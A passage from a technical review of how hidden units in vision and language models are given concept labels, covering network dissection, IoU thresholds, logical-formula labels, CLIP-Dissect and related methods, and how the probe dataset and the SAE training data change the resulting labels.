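| Network dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden's color and texture words fit only a minority of units. They also did badly on textures in the last layer, where raters accepted 39% of the automatic texture labels, compared with 96% of the human ones. For objects in that layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones.

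The comparison somewhat favors the human labels, because it included only units whose human description a first group of raters had accepted. More seriously, raters saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly, so they couldn't tell whether the label also fitted weaker activations or whether the unit missed other instances of the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of human checks in general.

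Cost is one reason for the shortcut. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check every image in a large dataset would cost about $600 for one unit and label. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing raters mainly the images that most affect the result, and by combining the ratings with a model's prediction of whether the concept is present.

### What dissection found about networks

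The main results of the 2017 work are about layers and networks rather than individual labels. In AlexNet, color and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and the last layer had more object and part detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. The researchers suggest that training a network to recognize scenes encourages it to detect the several objects in each one. Broden's labels may also explain part of the difference, since Oikarinen and colleagues consider them better suited to scene networks.

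Zhou and colleagues ranked architectures by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG came first when they divided that count by the number of units in the layer. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced more detectors, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

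The training task also mattered. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colorize black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no color. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, left accuracy about the same (50.5% with it and 50.0% without) but considerably reduced the number of detectors. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its units match human concepts. For baselines, Bau and colleagues dissected an untrained AlexNet and randomly rotated the units of a trained one.

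Zhou and colleagues also tracked units while retraining an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their labels and 117 changed. One changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. For most of the units that changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or color. This suggests that some object labels describe one use of a simpler visual pattern, which the network can later reuse for something else.

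### From single concepts to logical formulas

A single Broden label can describe a unit poorly even if the unit responds to something definite. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore allows labels that are logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula's mask marks the pixels where the formula is true, and the IoU calculation stays the same.

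There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the researchers used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of these to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, scores the resulting formulas, and keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

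Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Network dissection had labeled channel 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 5%. The best three-concept formula raised the IoU to 12%, and the best ten-concept formula raised it to 17%. The ten-concept formula joins eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings, so the channel seems to respond to sports fields in general. Across all channels, the mean IoU rose from 5.9% with one concept to 9.9% with up to ten.

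A search that allows ten concepts should reach at least as high an IoU as a search that allows one, because it can still return a one-concept formula. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that researchers can raise IoU artificially by lengthening formulas. They propose reporting several other measures alongside IoU, including specificity and sensitivity, and they search for a separate formula in each of several activation ranges.

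Higher IoU also does not mean that a formula describes one thing. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. It can be hard to tell which kind a channel is from its formula alone. For example, the concepts in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seem unrelated, but the images show that the channel responds to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.

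### Searching for the best formula exactly

Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best complete one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, given a maximum length and the usual ways of combining concepts.

The method avoids scoring most formulas by calculating limits on their possible IoU. Pixels with only one annotation are easy to handle. For example, joining two concepts with AND always removes these pixels, since none is annotated with both. For pixels with several annotations, the method calculates the largest and smallest possible overlap. This gives a maximum and a minimum for the IoU that each partial formula could lead to. The search drops a formula, and everything built on it, if its maximum is below another formula's minimum.

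On Broden, with formulas of up to three concepts, the exact search took about 96 minutes per unit and ordinary beam search took about 99. Versions of beam search with better guidance took about two minutes. The exact search returned a different formula from beam search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The gains in IoU were small. Among the ResNet-18 units whose formula changed, average IoU rose from 7.3% to 7.7%.

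Some of the new formulas had a different meaning but no higher IoU. Beam search labeled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that part of the label. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which restricts the exception to flowers. Both formulas mark the same pixels in the dataset, so their IoU is the same.

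### Labels without pixel annotations

Network dissection can only use concepts annotated in its probe dataset, so adding a concept requires new annotations. Two methods from 2022 remove this restriction.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word fits each probe image, and records the unit's average activation on each image. It then picks the word whose scores best match the activations. The scoring rule that worked best favors words that fit the images that activate the unit most, and penalizes words that fit almost any image. The candidates can come from any list, but Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. Labeling all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 took four minutes.

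CLIP-Dissect tested its method on the final layer of a scene classifier, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. For the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect got 58% exactly right and network dissection 44%. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts, but only network dissection used the annotations. This is good evidence that CLIP can replace the annotations for whole-scene concepts. The evidence is weaker for small objects, because averaging a channel's activations over the image discards their location.

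The second method, MILAN, writes free-form descriptions. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) showed people the 15 strongest images for each of about 20,000 units, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions per unit and trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to write description $d$ for a set of regions $E$, and another to estimate how common $d$ is overall. From 50 candidates, MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

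$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d).$$

The second term lowers the score of descriptions that people use for many units. MILAN can describe concepts that have no entry in Broden, such as splashes of water. It also makes mistakes that a fixed list would limit, such as labeling brass instruments as noodle dishes. Sometimes it describes the surroundings instead of the marked region.

Hernandez and colleagues measured how closely each method's labels resembled human descriptions, using a text-similarity score where higher is better. On four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, network dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and logical formulas between 0.01 and 0.03. The formulas probably score low because a list joined by OR doesn't read like something a person would write. In this test, network dissection used segmentation models (which assign a concept to each pixel) instead of a fixed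 set of annotations, which gave it a larger vocabulary.

A different test reverses this order, ranking network dissection above MILAN. Oikarinen and colleagues compared how well labels for a late layer of ResNet-50 predicted activations across all images, using a model similar to CLIP to judge which images contained each concept. The average correlation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for network dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. The two tests used different networks, so they do not strictly conflict. But MILAN imitates human descriptions of only the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, so a label can resemble those descriptions and still fail to predict the unit's activations on other images.

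### Open vocabularies

Newer segmentation models can mark the regions that match any list of words, so locations can be compared without human annotators. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used such a model to produce the masks for logical formulas. On a scene classifier, average IoU for the highest of five activation ranges was 7.9% with the model's masks and 7.0% with human annotations.

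The advantage of open-vocabulary labels was clearer for a network that classifies bird species. The researchers had no suitable human annotations for this network, and using annotated photographs of ordinary scenes instead produced labels such as "pool table" and "car". A hundred people rated how many of the concepts in a label were relevant to the network's task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The open-vocabulary labels averaged 4.3, while labels from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary averaged 2.6 and labels from the ordinary scenes averaged 1.5.

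Changing the annotator can also change the label. On the scene classifier, labels from human and automatic masks shared only 56% of their concepts in the highest activation range. In one case, the human masks produced the label "CD player" and the automatic masks produced "video player". Similar IoUs do not show which label is better, because each approach is scored against its own masks.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels units without a fixed list of concepts or marked images. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, half of them chosen because they activate the unit strongly. A language model receives the names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept based on the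 best three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. On average, the language model proposed the winning label for 25% of units. For one unit, the initial names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting".

On a benchmark that tests labels with generated images, LINE scored 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where guessing scores 0.5. The benchmark uses the same image generator as LINE. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed ahead. They therefore also measured how well labels predicted activations on real images. LINE again came first overall, with an average correlation about twice that of CLIP-Dissect.

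LINE's search favors narrow labels because it looks for whatever activates a unit most strongly. For the weightlifting unit, the language model proposed the more general label "table-based exercise", which scored lower even though Zaigrajew and colleagues think it captures the broader concept well. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, the search may explore only one of them. The search also needs a generator that can draw the right concept, and such a generator may not exist for specialized subjects such as medical scans.

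## How activation and score thresholds change the label

Network dissection uses an activation threshold (the top 0.5% of positions) and a score threshold (an IoU above 0.04). Moving the activation threshold changes which pixels the search compares with each concept, so a different concept may score highest. The score threshold applies after the search and only determines whether the highest-scoring concept counts as a label.

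### What an IoU of 0.04 means

If a unit's mask and a concept's annotated region each cover a share $a$ of the pixels in a set of images and overlap on a share $o$, their IoU is $o/(2a-o)$. An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to $o \approx 0.077a$, so the overlap covers about 7.7% of each.

If the unit's mask and the concept's mask each cover 0.5% of the pixels and are unrelated, about 0.5% of the unit's active area should fall on the concept. A share of 7.7% is about 15 times that, so the unit and the concept are associated. But over 92% of the active area, where the unit's activations are strongest, lies outside the concept.

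Masks of different sizes have a further limit. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller mask, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. If the unit is active on a share $a$ of the pixels and the concept covers a share $c$, then

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}.$$

With a 0.5% mask, a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can score at most 0.10, even if every active pixel shows the concept. Concepts that cover less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach 0.04, even with the greatest possible overlap. The table shows what a concept between these limits needs to reach 0.04.

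| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Label specificity at IoU 0.04 | Label sensitivity at IoU 0.04 | Specificity compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% | 100% | 200 times |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% | 46 times |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15 times |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% | 8 times |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% | 8 times |

The score threshold favors concepts that cover roughly as many pixels as the unit's mask. Colors are at a particular disadvantage. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven color names, so the average color covers about 9% of the pixels and can't score above 0.055. To reach the threshold of 0.04, a unit would need about 74% of its active area to be that color.

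These figures are approximate for real units, because dissection computes each IoU on only some of the images, and a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in those images.

### Moving the activation threshold

The activation threshold affects which concepts can qualify as a unit's label. When the threshold keeps the top 1% of activations, a concept can qualify only if it covers between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels. When it keeps the top 5%, the concept must cover at least 0.2%, and there is no upper limit.

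La Rosa and colleagues tested how much the labels change in practice by searching for logical formulas for 100 random units from a ResNet-18, with the threshold at the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations. They then repeated the search using ranges from just above zero up to the same percentages. As the ranges widened, colors made up a larger share of the labels and objects a smaller share. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, adds that scene labels became less common as the top range widened.

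A wider range gives a larger mask, which suits larger concepts, so mask size alone should shift labels from objects to colors. When a concept is smaller than the mask, its IoU can't exceed its area divided by the mask's area. If the mask covers 20% of the pixels, an object that covers 0.5% can't score above 0.025, while a color that covers 9% could reach 0.45. La Rosa and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that mask size fully explains the change in labels. One is that a larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts, whose IoU should approach 1 sooner, so the mix of labels should stay about the same, but this overlooks the limit on IoU.

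They also point out that colors and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. These seem to be areas within single images, in which case the comparison leaves out how many images contain each concept. In Broden, the average color appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object, so with equal areas per image it would cover about 120 times as many pixels.

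The third reason is much better, because mask size can't explain why activation ranges of equal size at the top and bottom gave different mixes of labels. This supports the view that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. It remains unclear how much of the shift toward colors comes from the units and how much from the arithmetic. Running the same search on random masks of each size would help separate the two.

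A wider mask also makes the score cut-off easier to pass. For a mask and a concept that are unrelated, the expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{ac}{a + c - ac}.$$

With a 0.5% mask, the score expected by chance is never more than 0.005, so the 0.04 cut-off is at least eight times chance for any concept. With a 20% mask, a color that covers 9% of the pixels scores 0.067 by chance, so a unit with random activations would qualify as a detector. Lowering the activation threshold enlarges the mask, so the score cut-off needs to rise too.

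### Why longer formulas score higher

Logical formulas give the search another way to raise IoU. Let $I$ be the number of pixels in the overlap between a formula and the unit's mask, and $U$ the number in their union. Adding "OR X" brings in $i$ more active pixels that show X and $e$ pixels that show X but are inactive. If X doesn't overlap the existing formula, the new IoU is

$$\frac{I + i}{U + e}, \quad \text{which is higher whenever} \quad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

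When a formula's IoU is 0.05, adding "OR X" improves it if X contributes more than one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones, so the unit can be inactive on about 95% of the pixels X contributes. Adding "AND NOT X" improves the IoU if it removes fewer than one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones. With over a thousand concepts, the search will nearly always find one that meets one of these conditions.

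In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for at least 99.8% of the units in each of four networks. La Rosa and Gilpin note that their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would go to 1 if formulas could be any length, so the estimate is useful only when length is limited.

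Some of these gains reflect a better description, as with the ResNet-18 channel whose label went from "bullring" to a list of sports grounds. But IoU rises in almost every case, so we can't use the rise to tell which units the longer formula describes better.

Makinwa and colleagues therefore proposed a second score, detection accuracy:

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{\text{images where the unit's mask overlaps the label}}{\text{images that contain the label}}$$

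This score measures how consistently the unit responds to the label, regardless of how much of the labeled area it covers. Adding concepts is less likely to raise it. If the unit overlaps the current formula in 60% of the images that contain the formula, adding a concept from other images raises the score only if the unit overlaps that concept in more than 60% of the images that contain it.

By this measure, single concepts did better than three-concept formulas for 56% of the units in ResNet-18, 54% in ResNet-50 and 56% in DenseNet-161. AlexNet was the exception, where three-concept formulas did better for 61% of units. When Makinwa and colleagues allowed up to ten concepts in ResNet-18, average IoU generally rose with formula length and average detection accuracy generally fell.

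La Rosa and colleagues later published averages that show in more detail what three-concept formulas change. They call label sensitivity "detection accuracy" when it is measured in pixels and "sample coverage" when it is measured in images. All labels in the table use the top 0.5% of activations.

| Average, one concept → three concepts | ResNet-18 (scenes) | AlexNet (scenes) | VGG-16 (ImageNet) |
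|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Label specificity | 14% → 15% | 15% → 14% | 11% → 10% |
| Label sensitivity | 15% → 18% | 13% → 11% | 11% → 10% |
| Images with the label where the unit overlaps it | 58% → 53% | 32% → 22% | 35% → 28% |

In AlexNet and VGG-16, average IoU rose although average specificity and sensitivity both fell. This can't happen for a single unit, because its IoU depends only on those two numbers and falls when both fall. It can happen in the averages if many one-concept labels have high specificity and low sensitivity, or the reverse, because IoU can't exceed the lower of the two. A formula can narrow the gap by bringing the label's area closer to the size of the unit's mask. The spread between units fits this explanation. In ResNet-18, the standard deviation fell from 17 to 10 percentage points for specificity and from 15 to 10 for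 sensitivity. So a good part of the gain in IoU probably comes from matching the label's size to the mask's.

A weakness of detection accuracy is that it doesn't count the unit's activations outside the label. When La Rosa chose labels by label sensitivity alone, average sensitivity in the highest of five activation ranges rose from 18% to 54%, but specificity fell from 22% to 3% and IoU from 0.09 to 0.03. Choosing by specificity alone has the opposite problem. According to La Rosa, the search then settles on combinations of colors because they cover the most area.

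Makinwa and colleagues had more success when they still chose formulas by IoU but stopped the search once detection accuracy no longer improved. This left 245 of the 512 ResNet-18 units with one concept. The researchers inspected these units and judged that for 179 of them, the single concept captured what the longer formula had described. For the other 66, the longer formulas had not improved detection accuracy.

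They also argue that detection accuracy is more informative than IoU about the network's predictions. For each unit, they measured how often the network correctly classified images where the unit was active and its three-concept formula was true. Across units, this rate had a correlation of 0.49 with detection accuracy and 0.12 with IoU. This only modestly supports the labels, since large, clear objects are probably easier both for a unit to detect and for the network to classify.

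### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

Bau and colleagues defend the 0.04 cut-off by saying that the networks rank in the same order at other cut-offs. Zhou and colleagues repeat this claim, but neither group gives figures for other cut-offs.

Even if the ranking of networks by number of detectors stays the same at every score cut-off, it supports only comparisons between networks. Suppose one network has 100 detectors at a cut-off of 0.04 and 50 at 0.08, while another has 60 and 30. The first has more detectors at both cut-offs, but each network loses half of its labels at the higher one. The stable ranking isn't evidence for or against those lost labels. It also doesn't address the effect of the activation threshold, which can change which concept scores highest for a unit.

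Freiesleben calls the 0.04 threshold "surprisingly low" and objects that it is unexplained. Only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass it, and only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts match any unit.

Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.30 each cover 46% of the other, so Freiesleben goes too far in reading IoU as a percentage match and saying that such regions match "only to 30%". For a large concept, even an IoU of 0.04 can mean that every active pixel shows the concept. But Freiesleben's main objection holds, because 0.04 can also mean that the label is wrong for 96% of the active area, and nobody can tell from the score which is the case. The success of the airplane channel in VGG-16 does little to support labels that barely pass the cut-off, since that channel's IoU was more than twice the cut-off.

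La Rosa and Gilpin still treat units with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so whether a unit counts as interpretable can depend on the search algorithm. In one of their examples, beam search labeled a unit "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The exact search rearranged the same concepts into "(white AND table) OR sink", which scored 0.040. In DenseNet-161, the units for which the two searches disagreed had an average IoU of 0.039 with beam search and 0.041 with the exact search.

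To save time, La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and then refining only the units whose beam search results are interpretable. The table-and-sink unit would not have received its better formula under that rule.

### Adjusting the thresholds or doing without them

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, as summarized in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), describes most labeling methods as combining a representation of the unit, a representation of the concept and a measure of similarity. The activation threshold is part of the unit's representation and IoU is the similarity measure, so researchers can replace either one without changing the other.

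One option is to keep the threshold and correct the score for chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe a version of IoU, used by Harth in 2022, that subtracts part of the overlap expected from a randomly scattered mask. For an image with $n$ pixels, a unit's mask $M$ and a label's mask $S$, the corrected overlap is

$$|M \cap S| - r\,\frac{|M|\,|S|}{n},$$

where $r$ sets the size of the correction. Harth wanted fewer scene labels, which cover whole images. For a scene, $|S| = n$ and the whole mask lies inside the label, so with $r = 1$ the corrected overlap is always zero. This removes scene labels that win only because they cover everything. It also removes them for a unit that really is active on beaches and nowhere else, because the correction works within each image and ignores which images activate the unit.

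Another option is to choose a threshold for each pair of unit and concept. *GAN Dissection* (2018) does this for networks that generate images:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(u > t;\; c)}{H(u > t,\; c)}$$

The numerator is the mutual information, meaning how much knowing whether the unit is active reveals about whether the concept is present. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 0 when the unit's activity and the concept's presence are unrelated, and 1 when each fully determines the other. Each concept gets its own threshold, so large concepts can have larger masks than small ones, which removes much of the size problem. The method chooses the threshold on separate validation data, so the threshold isn't simply fitted to the images used for the final score. However, the concepts are now scored against different masks. If "tree"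 scores highest with a low threshold and "sky" comes second with a high one, the two scores describe different parts of the unit's behavior.

A fixed cutoff such as the top 0.5% also selects images for units whose activations hardly vary. To avoid this, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) keeps a highly ranked image only if its activation is also several times the unit's median. In tests on ResNet-50, a CLIP-based score for the final layer's labels stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 as the required multiple rose from 4 to 12. The paper attributes this to the most informative images remaining in every case.

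That makes the method less sensitive to this setting on average. As with the ranking of networks, individual labels could change while the average stays stable. All the settings keep the strongest images, so the test provides little evidence about weaker activations. The rule would need to change for SAE features, because their median activation is usually zero.

Other methods don't use an activation threshold to decide when a unit is "on". CLIP-Dissect works with the unit's actual activations. Bouanani and colleagues do too when they check labels on real images using a correlation. They also measure how well the activations separate generated images of the label from random images.

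A method without an activation threshold may still need a score cut-off. CLIP-Dissect gives every unit its best-matching word, however poor the match. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which uses CLIP-Dissect to study vision transformers, therefore adds an adaptive cut-off on the similarity score and analyzes only the units above it. This is a reasonable way to choose which units to study, but units just above the cut-off have only slightly better labels than those just below it.

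Such labels are easier to judge when researchers publish the numbers behind the score. In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin list specificity and sensitivity next to IoU for each range of activations. In one range, labels based on human annotations had an average IoU of 0.29, with a specificity of 65% and a sensitivity of 35%. This means the labels cover most of what the units respond to in that range, but the units don't respond to most of what the labels cover.

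## How the probe dataset changes the label

Researchers compute exemplars, thresholds and overlaps on a probe dataset. Changing the dataset can therefore change a unit's label, even when the network and the labeling method stay the same.

### One neuron, several corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top-activating examples from each of three datasets suggested a clear label that didn't fit the examples from the other two. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples asked what a song meant. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

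To measure how common this was, the researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 activations at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each one most. For comparison, they did the same with random directions and drew sets of ten sentences at random.

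Two annotators read each set and noted any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
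| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random directions did as well as the neurons because similar sentences lie close together in BERT's final layer, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction include a group of similar ones. The patterns also changed with the corpus, with each neuron having 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora.

That average may come from very few neurons. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) also add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sets and that there were fewer neurons. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

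### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The patterns change partly because each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. For a given neuron and two corpora, the ranges of the top-ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other. Pooling the two corpora would then hide the change in pattern, because the pooled top ten would all come from one corpus.

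Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept has no direction at all. Sentences about mathematics sit close together, but no path through the space leads steadily toward more of them.

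Only a global concept would justify labeling a neuron "mathematics" without naming a corpus, but ten top sentences about mathematics could come from any of the three kinds of concept.

To look for global concepts, the researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Each word appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four corpora. That would almost never happen by chance, so BERT has some global directions, but most of the trends in any one corpus are not global. The words with the most consistent trends were mainly grammatical ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", partly because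 topical words are rarely common in all four corpora.

A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest fill 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. A label based on that question describes Quora at least as much as it describes the neuron. Outliers explain only part of the difference, since the patterns still changed between corpora after the researchers removed the farthest 1% or 10% of sentences.

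The study examined only one layer of one model in detail, with a brief, informal check of two earlier layers. It also used one set of activations for each whole sentence. Labels may depend less on the corpus when units have a separate activation for each token, because the exemplars then show which word activated the unit.

### Labels missing from the vocabulary

In network dissection, the dataset also determines which labels are possible. One unit in the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet got the label "horizontal lines" from people and "crosswalk" from dissection. Bau and colleagues regard these as different descriptions of a visual concept, but a detector of horizontal lines should also be active on window blinds and wooden siding, while a crosswalk detector should not.

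Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it responds to a concept that Broden lacks. Readers can at least tell from a low score that something is missing. The problem is harder to notice with the crosswalk unit, because a related concept matched well enough to become the label.

An open vocabulary such as CLIP-Dissect's could include "horizontal lines". But if crosswalks were the only striped objects in the probe images, "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk" would fit about equally well, as in the carton example.

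### The same network with two concept datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of the dataset directly. They dissected a ResNet-18 scene classifier once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both are part of Broden. In one layer, 123 units passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 on both datasets. These are five of them:

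| Unit | Label from ADE20K (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 318 | computer (0.08) | TV (0.25) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

The first two changes are small and partly reflect the words available in each dataset. In the other three, the labels are hard to reconcile. In their main text, Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 units with very different labels, and in their appendix they count 69, so about half of the labels depended on the dataset.

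A polysemantic unit could respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case the label from each dataset would be correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a concept's IoU depends on how common the concept is.

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. If they fill a tenth of each of those images, a mask of the top 0.5% of positions can reach an IoU for "dog" of at most 0.42 in Pascal and 0.10 in ADE20K. A unit that responds to horses could likewise score low for "horse" on a dataset with few horses.

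The researchers also trained classifiers to detect 32 concepts from the network's activations, once on each dataset, and compared the directions that the classifiers learned. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Many directions can separate the same examples, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents boxes differently in the two datasets. But a direction labeled "box" on one dataset is clearly not the only one that fits the label.

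Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network reached 75.7% accuracy with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so both datasets lack much of what the network learned to distinguish, and Pascal lacks more. The advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have annotated concepts, which is also why they tested dissection on only one network.

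### SAE features depend on data twice

The text used to train an SAE determines which features it learns, and the probe dataset then supplies the examples used to label them. Better labeling can't make up for poorly chosen training text, because researchers can't label a feature the SAE didn't learn.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. Both had 32,768 features and the same settings. Each explained about 81% of the variance in the model's activations on the kind of text it was trained on, and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

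The individual features differed more than these averages suggest. The chat SAE had a feature that was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The web-text SAE had only a broader feature for references to harm, which was often active on words such as "bomb". This is probably because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful requests, so a feature for such requests would do little to reduce the training error.

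The comparison used only one SAE per corpus, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. A study of how the corpus changes the features therefore needs several SAEs per corpus to measure how much the features vary when the corpus stays the same.

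Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how much an SAE misses on specialized text. They trained an SAE for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages, then added 1,024 features trained on what the original SAE failed to reconstruct in each domain.

| Text | Variance explained by the original SAE | With the added features |
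|---|---|---|
| General web text | 72% | 72% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% |
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |

The large gains suggest that the model's activations contained structure that the original dictionary had no features for. However, the gap varies between SAEs. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B explained 66% of the variance on Russian text and 67% on general text.

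*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) recommends training SAEs on a single domain. It reports that SAEs trained on medical text learned features that were more specific and more interpretable than the medical features in a general-purpose set. With this approach, researchers need a new dictionary and new labels for each domain.

The training text can also affect how reproducible the features are. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs from different random starting weights and counted how many features had a close match in the other SAE. For the language model Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's training data. But in all five models where they compared self-generated text with ordinary web text, at least one of two web corpora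 gave more reproducible features.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, as training data increases, an SAE's reconstruction and similar measures level off before its features become reproducible. An SAE can therefore perform well overall even if its features are not reproducible.

### The same meaning in another language

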